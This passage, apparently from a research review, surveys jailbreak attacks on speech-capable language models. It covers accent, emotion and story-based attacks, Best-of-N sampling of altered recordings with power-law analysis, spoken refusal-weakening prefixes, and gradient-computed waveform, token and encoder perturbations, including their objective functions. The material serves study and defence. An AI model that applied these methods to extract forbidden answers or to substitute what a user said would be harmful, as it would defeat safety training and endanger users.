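Chen, Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why newer models might be more exposed. Developers train these models to represent a spoken sentence much as they represent the same sentence in text. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the representations of spoken and typed jailbreaks. Then the probabilities of an unsafe answer in the two forms obey

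|*P*(unsafe given speech) − *P*(unsafe given text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

As δ approaches zero, a jailbreak that works in text must also work in speech. When δ reaches 2, the right-hand side equals 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, so the formula allows any difference.

For the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model, the estimated divergence for the persuasion method was 0.02, which allows a gap of at most 0.10 between the harm scores. The scores were 0.84 and 0.75, a gap of 0.09. For a second method, the divergence was 0.22, the limit 0.33 and the gap 0.25. For the method that relies on formatting, and for all three methods on InteractiveOmni, the estimated divergences were above 3, so the formula sets no useful limit on the gap. The results fit the theory where it applies, but that is only two cases. The divergences are also rough estimates from a classifier used to tell spoken from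 typed inputs.

Chen, Yu and colleagues treat a cascaded model as the extreme case in which δ is zero and transfer is guaranteed. That holds only if the recogniser returns the original text exactly, and the word error rate for the computed attack was 49 per cent. The formula also implies that closer alignment between speech and text transfers refusals as well as successful attacks. If the model reliably refuses a typed request and represents the spoken version almost identically, it must refuse that version too, which may be why plain requests scored so low in both forms.

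Someone with access only to a voice interface can prepare the wording of a jailbreak on another model. Chen, Yu and colleagues chose jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and played the spoken versions to the other four models, where they scored 0.48, 0.58 and 0.71. Two audio-only attacks made directly on those four models scored 0.21 and 0.27. The comparison favours the prepared jailbreaks, though, because the researchers had already discarded the ones that failed on Qwen3-Omni, while the audio-only attacks were tested on all 100 requests.

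### Accent and language

Roh and colleagues tested the effect of accent by using the same 400 English requests in different accents. For what they call natural accents, they used text-to-speech voices trained on English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. For synthetic accents, they used voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read the English text. They tested five models with comparatively high refusal rates: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox.

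With clean recordings, attacks in natural accents succeeded 2.54 per cent of the time on average, against 2.02 per cent for US English. Both rates amount to about ten forbidden answers per model and voice, so the difference could easily be chance. Each natural accent had only one voice, so even a clear difference might have come from the voice rather than the accent. Synthetic accents averaged 11.42 per cent, from 2.78 per cent for the Chinese voices to 19.33 per cent for the Japanese ones. This is a real effect of delivery with the wording held fixed. But a Japanese voice program reading English may make errors that no Japanese speaker of English would make, and the result may reflect faulty synthesis more than accent.

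Roh and colleagues also translated 520 requests into five languages. Because translation changes the wording, they tested the same translations as text. Across English and the five other languages, the average jailbreak success rate was 3.86 per cent for typed requests and 6.23 per cent for spoken ones. The difference was largest in German, at 3.92 per cent typed and 12.31 per cent spoken, which is the "3.1×" ratio in the paper's abstract. In Portuguese the two rates were nearly equal.

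The most striking figures come from recordings with added reverberation. When Roh and colleagues simulated the echo of a room, the success rate of Kenyan-accented requests to MERaLiON rose from 4 per cent to 61.25 per cent. However, a speech recogniser made more errors on those echoing recordings than there were words in them, and it is hard to see how a model could properly answer so many requests that were so unclear. Roh and colleagues did check Llama Guard 3 against human judgement, and found that it wrongly called safe answers unsafe only 1.6 per cent of the time. But they used recordings with a mild echo, which recognisers handled well, so that error rate may not hold for heavily distorted speech.

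### Unequal safety for ordinary speakers

If a model refused harmful requests less reliably in some accents, this would affect people who speak that way naturally as well as attackers who choose the accent. For example, if refusals were less reliable in Kenyan English, a teenager in Nairobi who asked about self-harm would have weaker protection than one in Chicago who asked the same question. A developer who tested only with American voices would not notice the difference. Feng, Liu and colleagues similarly point out that people acting in good faith may trigger unsafe answers through the emotion in their voices.

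Clean recordings give little evidence that this happens with natural accents, but recordings with added reverberation give more. In the simulated room, the average success rate was about 28 per cent for US English and 32 per cent for the six natural accents. With another reverberation effect, the rates were about 18 and 35 per cent. People use voice assistants in kitchens and hallways, so the second gap would matter if it were real. The tests used only one synthetic voice per accent and a judge of uncertain accuracy, so they don't establish that it is, but the results justify a proper test with several human speakers for each accent in the same rooms.

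Such a test should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests in each accent. A developer might respond to weak protection by making the model refuse more often when speech is hard to recognise, and people with less familiar accents would then have more harmless requests refused. Accuracy matters too, because Roh and colleagues found that the models answered 90.4 per cent of harmless spoken questions correctly in English and between 58.0 and 65.8 per cent in the other five languages. Speakers of those five languages may therefore receive answers that are both less safe and less useful.

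### Emotion and speaker style

Feng, Liu and colleagues ran the best-controlled study of vocal delivery. They synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, which produced 8,320 recordings. They kept the words and the speaker's characteristics constant, and remade any recording if fewer than three trained listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity. They then tested ten models and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

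The unsafe rate varied with emotion in every model, but not in the same direction. For SALMONN-13B, it ranged from 70.8 per cent with anger to 81.0 per cent with disgust. SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT gave the most unsafe answers to the neutral voice. Some differences were tiny, such as Qwen2.5-Omni's range of 0.13 to 0.38 per cent, which is two to six unsafe answers out of 1,560.

Feng, Liu and colleagues conclude that most models are least safe when the speaker's emotion is of medium intensity. Their figures support this for only five of the ten models, and they tested intensity only for the emotion that had already drawn the most unsafe answers from each model. The clearest effect in the study was at high intensity. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 16.9 per cent of requests in a very angry voice, against 3.7 per cent at medium anger and 3.3 per cent in a neutral voice. With 520 recordings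 in each group, this difference is too large to put down to chance.

These results can be reconciled with *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which found that current models rely heavily on words and make little use of the sound of emotion. When only the voice conveyed the emotion, the models did little better than guessing. But the sound of an emotion could affect a model's answer even if the model can't name the emotion. Angry speech also differs in loudness, pitch and pace, and any of these could change the model's internal representation enough to turn a borderline refusal into compliance.

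Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StyleBreak*, varied more features of the voice at once. They combined seven emotional states (including neutral), five age groups and two genders into 70 speaking styles, and trained a small network to choose a promising style for each request. They tested 200 requests on four open models: Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON, Ultravox and Qwen2.5-Omni. Within three tries per request, the full method improved success rates by 7.1 to 22.3 per cent, depending on the attack they combined it with.

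In the full method, GPT-4 rewrites the request with emotional phrases and hesitations before the voice is synthesised, so the headline improvement combines the effects of wording and voice. In a preliminary test of six requests in 20 styles on Qwen2-Audio, Li and colleagues found that the most effective style differed from one request to the next. This agrees with the emotion study, where each model had its own weak point, although chance alone would also produce some variation.

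### Spoken stories

Some attacks reword the request as a story or conversation. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested newer models with, among other attacks, the voice-based fiction that Shen and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o in 2024. Its mean harm score was 0.24 overall and 0.06 on the later version of GPT-4o, compared with 0.04 for plain spoken requests. OpenAI may have trained the model against this kind of story since 2024. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni never refused the attack, but its harm score was only 0.36, which suggests that it often continued the story without giving much dangerous information. Another attack, which sets the request inside a dialogue, averaged 0.62 across the five models but only 0.28 on GPT-4o.

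*Now You Hear Me* also relies on spoken narratives. A high success rate for such an attack can come from the plot, the narrator's delivery or both. To measure how much the delivery adds, researchers have to send the same story as text and again in a flat voice. Delivery can add almost nothing, as in the persuasion results on GPT-4o, which were 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken.

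## Repeated sampling of altered recordings

Changing the voice or accent usually moves the success rate by a few percentage points. Best-of-N sampling raises it much more with changes that are no more sophisticated, because the attacker makes them at random and keeps trying. On each try, the attacker makes new changes to the original recording, for example to its pitch, speed or background sound, and sends the result to the model. A listener can still understand the words. A judge checks each answer, and the attack stops at the first forbidden answer or after *N* tries.

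The attacker learns nothing from a failed try, so the order of the tries does not matter. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out that sending all *N* versions at once would be equivalent to sending them one at a time.

### The December 2024 experiment

Hughes and colleagues applied a combination of six kinds of alteration to 159 spoken requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the results alongside those for typed requests, which they altered by scrambling and changing letters.

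| Model | Spoken requests, up to 7,200 tries | Typed requests, up to 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4o (Realtime interface for speech) | 71% | 87% |
| DiVA | 87% | not tested |

The two Gemini models were more vulnerable to speech than to typed text, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that models are generally more vulnerable to either one. Hughes and colleagues tested the Gemini models with an optional safety filter in Google's interface turned off, reasoning that an attacker would also turn it off.

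Human reviewers checked every answer that the judge flagged. They overturned 2 per cent of the verdicts for GPT-4o's audio answers, 11 per cent for Gemini Pro and 14 per cent for Gemini Flash. Some false alarms occurred because Gemini captioned or transcribed the recording instead of answering or refusing. Each false alarm had already stopped the sampling for that request, so a request could count as a failure even though later tries might have succeeded. This lowers the published success rates slightly, but the reviewers' standard raises them, because they accepted any relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

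These results are for models from 2024. Hughes and colleagues presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and Feng and colleagues have since tried a much shorter version of the loop on ten open models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on the commercial audio models of 2026, though a less prominent one may exist. The code and recordings needed for a repeat should be available, since Hughes and colleagues announced that they were releasing both. They had first warned other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

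### From one chance to many

If each of *N* independent tries has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At a 2 per cent chance per try, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A model that fails to refuse a request only once in 10,000 tries would look safe in an ordinary test, but 7,200 tries would succeed at least once about half the time.

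Measured success rates rise far more slowly than they would if every request had the same chance of success on each try. For typed requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 7.7 per cent after 50 tries. With equal chances, that figure would imply about a 0.16 per cent chance per try, and the rate would reach 80 per cent after 1,000 tries and practically 100 per cent after 7,200. They measured 29.6 per cent after 1,000 tries and 47.7 per cent after 7,200.

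The curve they fitted instead is a power law:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The logarithm is natural. The left-hand side is 0 when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant *a* is the value of the left-hand side at a single try, so a larger *a* means a more resistant model, and *b* measures how much extra tries help. The law is a straight line with slope −*b* when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes.

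For the Gemini example, a curve through the measured rates at 50 and 7,200 tries has *a* ≈ 6.8 and *b* ≈ 0.25. It gives about 30 per cent at 1,000 tries, almost exactly the measured rate, and 51 per cent at 10,000, where the measured rate was 49.7. With *b* at 0.25, ten times as many tries reduce the negative logarithm of the success rate only to 56 per cent of its previous value.

Hughes and colleagues also used the law to predict final success rates from the first 1,000 tries. The average error was 2.5 percentage points for audio, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images. The predictions tended to be too low for models with high final rates.

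If a defence makes *a* one and a half times as large and leaves *b* at 0.25, an attacker can restore the old success rate with 1.5⁴, or about five, times as many tries. A defence that lowered *b* would make each further try less useful. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that circuit breaking, a defence that interrupts harmful processing inside the model, seemed to change the slope somewhat on a text model. The author expected filters on inputs and outputs to change it more, but had not yet tested this.

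### Why the curve is so flat

The simple formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success per try, but some requests are harder than others. If half of them had a 2 per cent chance per try and the other half a 0.01 per cent chance, then after 100 tries 87 per cent of the first half would have succeeded but only 1 per cent of the second, or 44 per cent overall. After 1,000 tries, virtually all of the first half would have succeeded and the overall rate would be 55 per cent, so any further increase would have to come from the harder requests.

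Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what spread of difficulty produces a power law. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of requests whose chance per try is *p*. The average failure rate after *N* tries is the integral of (1 − *p*)ᴺ*f*(*p*) over all values of *p*. If *f*(*p*) behaves like *Cp*^(*b*−1) when *p* is close to zero, with *C* a constant, then for large *N*

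average failure rate ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *N*^(−*b*)

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is just a number once *b* is fixed. When failures are rare, −log(success rate) is nearly equal to the failure rate, and the fitted law follows. They also proved the converse: under mild assumptions, a power law in the number of tries requires this kind of pile-up of very hard requests near zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that each request in the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues followed the simple formula when taken alone, and that only the average over requests followed the power law. The text model Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. It eventually gave a forbidden answer to every request, so no nearly impossible requests remained, and its curve fell faster than a power law. The check is not fully independent, because six researchers worked on both papers. It also includes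 models that had no audio runs, so at least part of the evidence comes from text.

The audio experiments show directly that some requests are harder than others. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 random combinations of alterations to all 159 requests and counted how many combinations worked on each. For the human recordings, a request's difficulty on Gemini Flash correlated with its difficulty on Gemini Pro at 0.58. The value of *b* therefore depends partly on which requests the benchmark contains. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help create the power law by choosing problems with a spread of difficulty.

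Researchers now dispute whether the curve is a power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts upwards as *N* grows. In Biroli's model, the barriers that requests must overcome follow roughly a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. The model has five fitted constants, and values fitted on up to 100 alterations predicted results at 10,000. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a switch from power-law to exponential improvement. Biroli replies that the switch may come from the finite size of the test set. A list of 159 requests has a hardest member, and once only a few requests remain, the average has to behave like the simple exponential formula.

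Biroli tested small open text models, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt, so the result may not carry over to audio. But a rising exponent would help explain why the 2024 forecasts fell short for the most vulnerable models. Hughes and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their estimation method, which assumed that any request that failed on every observed try could never succeed. Both effects may be at work, but in either case there is some support for forecasting to ten times the observed number of tries and very little for forecasting to a thousand times.

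### What did not work

In an appendix on audio, Hughes and colleagues describe at unusual length the failures that led them to repeated sampling. They first applied single alterations to requests in a synthetic voice. Across all the models and a wide range of strengths, the best single alteration added only about 5 percentage points to the success rate. Background speech rarely helped, and speeding speech up until it was hard to follow reduced the success rate almost to zero. Changing the accent or tone of voice added at most 5 points on the Gemini models, and the effect varied somewhat more on DiVA.

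Adding echo also made hardly any difference. This conflicts with the large increases Roh and colleagues measured, even though both studies tested DiVA. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the conflict is another reason to be cautious about the very high rates for recordings with echo.

The next hope was a universal combination of alterations, one that an attacker could find once and apply to every request. None of the 480 random combinations broke more than 4 per cent of the requests on either Gemini model. Three more deliberate searches did little better:

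- Stacking the most promising single alterations by hand raised the success rate on the requests used for the search, but made no significant difference on new ones. The best combination reached 5 per cent on Gemini Flash and 8 per cent on Gemini Pro.
- An automatic search added one alteration at a time and kept whatever helped. It made moderate progress on its 60 training requests. On a separate set, most versions of the search ended below the success rate of the unaltered recordings.
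- An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, showed no steady improvement. Hughes and colleagues call this result preliminary and think that access to the model's word probabilities might help.

Two ideas that relied on sounds other than speech also failed. The Gemini models could not understand Morse code, or learn it from examples, and generally described it as a series of beeps. When the researchers played gunfire or explosions and asked in writing about the object making the noise, the models still refused. Safety training in text seems to have carried over well in this case, though the test was small.

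Successful recordings were also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues sent each file that had worked on Gemini Flash another 200 times, and the median rate of forbidden answers was only about 2 per cent. For more than half of the files, a refusal was still by far the most likely response. A minority of fairly dependable files raised the average to the 15 per cent given earlier. Typed jailbreaks found by the same loop worked again 30 per cent of the time, and image jailbreaks 25 per cent.

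Small changes made the already unreliable recordings much less reliable. Adding a polite word at each end of the spoken request, before applying the same alterations, cut the average success rate from 14.6 to 2.5 per cent. Speeding up the recording slightly cut it by a factor of ten. Even remaking the file with identical alterations lowered the rate to 9.7 per cent. The new file sounded the same, but more than half of the numbers in its waveform had changed slightly because the software was not perfectly repeatable.

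Hughes and colleagues conclude that audio models are highly sensitive to small changes in sound. Selection accounts for part of the drop in success after a file is edited. The loop picks out files with an unusually high chance of success, and an edited file is partly a new draw, so its chance should fall back towards the ordinary level. But selection could not produce this drop if the model responded almost identically to nearly identical sounds. This sensitivity may also explain why step-by-step improvement failed, since a small change to a successful recording usually makes it fail.

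Hughes and colleagues found little pattern in which alterations worked. The successful ones had no visible relation to the subject of the request. A statistical classifier given the alterations and a representation of the original recording scored 0.65 at telling successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the representation, it scored slightly higher, at 0.68. Successful alterations did tend to resemble one another, which the researchers tentatively attributed to sounds unlike those in the models' training data.

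How much the unreliability matters depends on who is attacking. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares the usual way of counting successes with a stricter one that requires every try to work. A file with a 15 per cent chance of working on each try would work three times in a row in only about one of every 300 sets of three tries. A user seeking a forbidden answer can ignore the failures, but these recordings are poorly suited to a stranger who may get only one try.

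### Random answers and random alterations

Chance enters the loop through both the model's answers and the alterations. Biroli separates the two in a formula for *N* alterations with *M* answers to each:

success rate = average over requests of { 1 − [average over alterations of (1 − *p*)ᴹ]ᴺ }

Here *p* is the chance that one answer to one altered version of a request is forbidden. The 2024 audio experiment used one answer per alteration, so *M* was 1.

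To test how often random variation in the models' answers is enough for a jailbreak, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered recording 500 times. With the same number of tries, altered recordings had three times the success rate on GPT-4o and 4.75 times the rate on Gemini Pro.

The alterations could still matter, however, even if they don't weaken the model's refusals on average. Suppose that, for a given request, half of all possible alterations have no chance of success and the other half each have a 4 per cent chance, for an average of 2 per cent. If the attacker uses a fresh alteration each time, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 87 per cent. If the attacker picks one alteration at random and sends it 100 times, the chance is about 49 per cent, because half the time the chosen file can never succeed. An unaltered recording is also a single file, and for many requests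 it may have no chance of success. Variety therefore helps even if the typical alteration does nothing, which fits the finding that single alterations hardly raise the success rate.

The same pattern appears in other media. Altered versions of typed requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as plain repetition, so the gain in audio was at or below the low end of that range. Hughes and colleagues also ran the loop with the deliberate randomness in the model's answers set to its minimum. Success fell in every medium, and most for audio. They suggest that the systems filter incoming sound heavily, which would weaken the effect of the alterations and make success depend more on randomness in the answers. On this evidence, the loop mainly exploits variability that language models show with any kind of input, and altering sound produces that variability somewhat less efficiently than scrambling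 letters does.

### Prefixes that worked better in speech

An experiment on wording provides stronger evidence of a weakness specific to sound. Hughes and colleagues had a language model write prefixes meant to weaken refusals of whatever request came next. An automated search tried each prefix on four requests at a time and revised it based on the results. For the audio tests, text-to-speech software read the prefix aloud before the request. The researchers collected 164 prefixes from searches on Gemini Flash in both speech and text, then tested all of them on both Gemini models without altering the sound.

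| | Average success rate per prefix | Best prefix | Any of the prefixes, sampled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, spoken | 33.8% | 76.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, typed | 5.4% | 37.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, spoken | 5.8% | 34.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, typed | 1.4% | 9.4% | 42.1% |

On Gemini Flash, 161 of the 164 prefixes broke more requests when spoken than when typed, and 44 prefixes broke more than 10 per cent of requests when spoken but none of them when typed. The best spoken prefix was close to the universal attack that the acoustic searches had failed to find. Spoken prefixes worked across different requests far better than any change of pitch or speed.

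The way Hughes and colleagues collected the prefixes might bias this comparison. A search run on spoken requests tends to find prefixes that suit speech, and they do not report how many prefixes came from each kind of search. However, they report that prefixes were generally more effective in speech whichever medium the search had used. The same pattern appeared less strongly on Gemini Pro, on which they had not run these searches, with 129 of the 164 prefixes doing better when spoken.

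Combining a prefix with random alterations raised the success rate after 6,000 tries from 59 to 87 per cent on Gemini Pro and from 70 to 94 per cent on Gemini Flash. With the prefix, the attack reached 59 per cent on Pro after 31 tries and 70 per cent on Flash after 24.

It is still unclear why speech made the prefixes so much stronger. Hughes and colleagues compared the prefixes' length, themes and phrasing and found nothing that distinguished those that worked only in speech from those that also worked in text. One plausible reason is that Google had trained the Gemini 1.5 models to refuse such prefixes mainly in text. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much of the safety training used audio.

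## Attacks computed from a model's weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a recording would make a chosen answer more likely. In repeated sampling, a failed attempt doesn't show the attacker what to change next.

### The objective

Most of these attacks solve some version of one problem. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, give a general form which, without its optional terms, is:

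choose *δ* to minimise −(1/*m*) Σᵢ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *x* + *δ*, *t*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁), with |*δ*ⱼ| ≤ *ε* for every *j*

The original waveform is *x*, and the perturbation *δ* is a list of numbers of the same length. Any accompanying text is *t*. The attacker chooses *r*, an opening for the answer that is *m* tokens long and agrees to the request. The probability that the model gives each token of that opening, given the tokens before it, is *p*. The limit *ε* caps how far any single number in the waveform may move. Because −log *p* is 0 when a token is certain and grows as the token becomes less likely, minimising the average makes the whole opening likely. The computer repeatedly calculates the gradient, adjusts *δ* slightly and cuts back any value that exceeds the limit, without changing the model's weights.

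Attackers target the opening of an answer because a model that starts by agreeing often goes on to comply. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. The method can still fail after the opening. In one example from *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for a malicious script gave the intended opening, then explained how to write a script for a short film.

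The attack also has to make the opening very likely. If a model gives each of eight tokens a probability of one half, the full opening appears in only one of 256 sampled answers on average. Fang and colleagues tried stopping their calculation at three levels of the model's confidence in the opening. On Qwen3-Omni, stopping at the lowest level instead of the highest cut the success rate, as judged by a language model, from 87 to 32 per cent. The share of answers that did not begin with a refusal fell only from 100 to 92 per cent.

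An attacker can adjust all 80,000 numbers in a five-second recording. Changing each value *j* by a small amount *δ*ⱼ changes the quantity being minimised by about Σ*g*ⱼ*δ*ⱼ, where *g*ⱼ is the gradient for that value. If no value may change by more than *ε*, the largest reduction is about *ε*Σ|*g*ⱼ|. This sum can be large even when each term is tiny, because it has 80,000 terms. A recording twice as long, with gradients of similar size, would allow about twice the reduction. The approximation holds only for small changes, so attackers recalculate the gradient after every step.

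*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* clearly shows the effect of a sound's length on its ability to silence a model, which is disruption rather than a jailbreak. Ma, Qian and colleagues at Cambridge (2025) placed one computed sound before many different recordings. On Qwen2-Audio, the sound silenced no answers at 0.64 seconds, 95.5 per cent at 1.6 seconds, and all of them at 3.2 seconds, or 51,200 values.

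### Where the gradient stops

SpeechGPT turns speech into discrete tokens before its language model receives it. The encoder describes each short frame of sound with a vector *v*, and a tokenizer replaces that vector with the number of the nearest stored reference point *c*ₖ:

token = the *k* that minimises |*v* − *c*ₖ|²

This works like rounding. Both 2.30 and 2.31 round to 2, so a small change in the input leaves the output the same and the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two tokens, the output jumps and there is no gradient. In both cases, the calculation gives no direction in which to change the sound.

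In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2025) avoid this problem by running two separate searches. They first search for audio tokens that make the chosen opening likely. They then search for a waveform that the encoder places close to the reference points for those tokens. The distance to a reference point changes smoothly, so the second search can use gradients.

The attack in the SpeechGPT study by Ma and colleagues (not the Cambridge group) is split in a similar way but needs no gradients from the language model. The researchers try substitute tokens and keep those that bring the model closer to the chosen answer. They then generate a sound from the tokens with a program called a vocoder, and adjust it until the tokenizer returns the tokens they wanted.

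Kang and colleagues present this obstacle as a general feature of audio-language models. However, one of the three models they tested, Qwen2-Audio, passes continuous vectors to its language model, and their method can skip the token search on such models.

Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) point out in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* that ordinary software for converting waveforms into spectrograms often blocks gradients too. They chose four models without gradient shattering and rewrote parts of the conversion software. White-box results therefore come disproportionately from models that suit gradient-based attacks, and a model's absence from those results is not evidence that it resists attack.

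### Waveforms, universal sounds, tokens and encoders

The calculation can alter the recording of one request, produce a single "universal" sound for many requests, choose audio tokens, or target only the encoder's output. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) computed universal sounds, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) computed its attack without using the language model. The figures for the 2024 attack *SpeechGuard* come from a later test by Fang and colleagues.

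| Target of the calculation | Work | Model and success rate | Test material | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole waveform | *SpeechGuard*, as run by Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni 42%, Qwen2.5-Omni 49%, LLaMA-Omni 34% | 50 spoken requests in two voices | Answer complies, according to a language model |
| Sound added to the waveform | Kang and colleagues | SpeechGPT 60%, Qwen2-Audio 88%, LLaMA-Omni 75% | 520 spoken requests | Answer is harmful and fits the request, according to a language model |
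| Universal sound | Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN-7B 20–37% | 60 typed requests, with recordings not used in the calculation | Answer is toxic, biased, dangerous, false or otherwise objectionable |
| Discrete tokens | Ma and colleagues | SpeechGPT 89% | 60 spoken questions | Forbidden answer, judged mainly by people |
| Encoder output | Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio 73–93% | 1,000 recordings from each of three collections | Model transcribes exactly the phrase the attacker chose |

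These studies counted such different things that their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. Even within one study, the success rate before the attack matters. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, unaltered spoken requests already succeeded 52 per cent of the time on LLaMA-Omni, so the attack added 23 percentage points. On Qwen2-Audio, it added 87 points to a base of 1.5 per cent.

Fang and colleagues' results show why the choice of target answer matters. In their tests, the *SpeechGuard* attack removed refusals in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, but their judge found compliance in fewer than half. On LLaMA-Omni it did worse than the unaltered requests, which succeeded 49 per cent of the time. One version of their own attack also alters the entire waveform, but it succeeded 87, 65 and 71 per cent of the time on the same three models. Most of the improvement probably comes from two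 changes to the objective, which bases the target answer's opening on how each model answers harmless questions and penalises answers that end straight after it. Kang and colleagues likewise found that an opening fitted to the model and request worked better than a fixed one on all three models they tested.

Fang and colleagues also tested AdvWave, which had success rates of 45 per cent on Qwen3-Omni, 4 per cent on Qwen2.5-Omni and 68 per cent on LLaMA-Omni. AdvWave's code is not public, so they ran a reimplementation, which may partly explain these low figures.

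Gupta and colleagues left the text empty while calculating their sounds, so that the sounds would not depend on the request. They tested each sound with typed requests that SALMONN-7B normally refused. To make a sound that also worked with different recordings, they calculated a one-second prefix on four recordings and tested it on a fifth. It succeeded on 28 per cent of requests on average, while a prefix calculated on all five and played alone succeeded on 40 per cent. Their judge counted rude language and political opinion as successes, so these rates cover more than dangerous instructions. Unprocessed random noise succeeded on 8 per cent in the same study.

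The 89 per cent for SpeechGPT looks less remarkable beside the other attacks in the same experiment. A spoken fictional scenario, which needs no access to the model's internals, worked 75 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues also calculated tokens with no spoken request, and these worked 83 per cent of the time. With 60 questions, the gap between 83 and 89 per cent is only three or four answers. The experiment therefore gives little support to their suggestion that meaningful speech makes the attack stronger.

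Ziv and colleagues calculated one perturbation for each of three short phrases, so that the encoder's output for any recording would resemble its output for the phrase. In simplified form, they minimised the average over recordings of

1 − cos( Encoder(*x* + *δ*), Encoder(*x*_target) )

where the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They calculated it frame by frame, so the perturbed recording had to follow the phrase throughout. This used half the memory of a calculation through the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast.

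The attack only makes the model treat one recording as if someone had spoken another phrase. If that phrase were a harmful request, the language model could still refuse it, as Qwen2-Audio usually did with plain spoken requests in most of the studies that tested it. None of the three phrases asked for forbidden information, so the experiment is not evidence that the attack can overcome a refusal. It is strong evidence that an attacker can replace what the user said, which matters for audio prompt injection.

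### The effect of perturbation limits

Gupta and colleagues found that stricter limits on the added noise did not consistently weaken the attack. With one recording, a child's question about mountains, the success rate was 33 per cent without a limit and 57 per cent under a limit so strict that, they report, the noise was inaudible. With a piece of music, the same limit lowered the rate from 40 to 27 per cent.

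A stricter limit cannot improve the best possible solution to the objective, because a looser limit allows all the same perturbations. The mountain result must therefore have another cause. The calculation may have stopped at a poor solution, or the perturbation that best fitted the training sentences may have worked less well on the test requests. With only 60 requests, chance may also have contributed.

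Ma and colleagues did find that a looser limit on changes to the sound raised the success rate on SpeechGPT, to above 93 per cent. A plausible reason is that SpeechGPT uses discrete tokens. Any slight change in sound can alter the continuous vectors in SALMONN, but in SpeechGPT a change has no effect unless it moves a frame to a different reference point. If the limit is too strict, the finished sound may never produce the tokens the attacker selected.

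A numerical limit is also a poor guide to whether a person would notice the change. Fang and colleagues call the perturbation in their experiments moderate. The original speech had on average about 115 to 175 times its power, and noise at that level can still be audible. Kang and colleagues state in their abstract that their sounds are "indistinguishable from natural sounds", but the altered recordings scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on their scale, which combines two computed measures with human ratings, compared with 1 for unaltered recordings.

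### Which parts of the sound matter

Some of the 80,000 values in a five-second recording are much more useful to an attacker than others. Fang and colleagues divided each recording into stretches of sound, each corresponding to one of the encoder's early vectors. They call these vectors audio tokens, although they are continuous. They measured each stretch's gradient energy by summing the squared gradients of its values. On Qwen3-Omni, the top 16 per cent of tokens, or about ten out of 60, accounted for 90 per cent of the energy.

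They then altered only the quarter of tokens with the most energy at each step. The success rate on Qwen3-Omni was 86 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when they altered every token. It fell to 67 per cent when they altered a tenth of the tokens and 38 per cent when they altered a twentieth. On Qwen2.5-Omni, altering only a quarter lowered the rate from 65 to 53 per cent on one set of requests but did not lower it on a second set.

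When Fang and colleagues altered the whole waveform first and then deleted the less important parts, the success rate on Qwen3-Omni fell to 1 per cent, which suggests that three quarters of a finished perturbation cannot be discarded. In the successful version, the selected quarter could change at every step, so the final perturbation may have covered more than a quarter of the recording. Squaring the gradients also exaggerates the concentration, because a value with a third of another's gradient has only a ninth of its energy but could contribute a third as much to a small change in the objective.

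Wang and colleagues made a similar selection by frequency, choosing bands that strongly affected the forbidden answer but had little effect on speech recognition. They then calculated one universal perturbation in those bands. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio with 104 spoken requests not used in the calculation, and measured the model's word errors when it transcribed ordinary speech with the same perturbation added.

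| Frequency bands altered | Success rate | Word error rate on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| Selected bands | 92.3% | 3.6% |
| The same number of bands, chosen at random | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| All bands | 78.9% | 13.7% |

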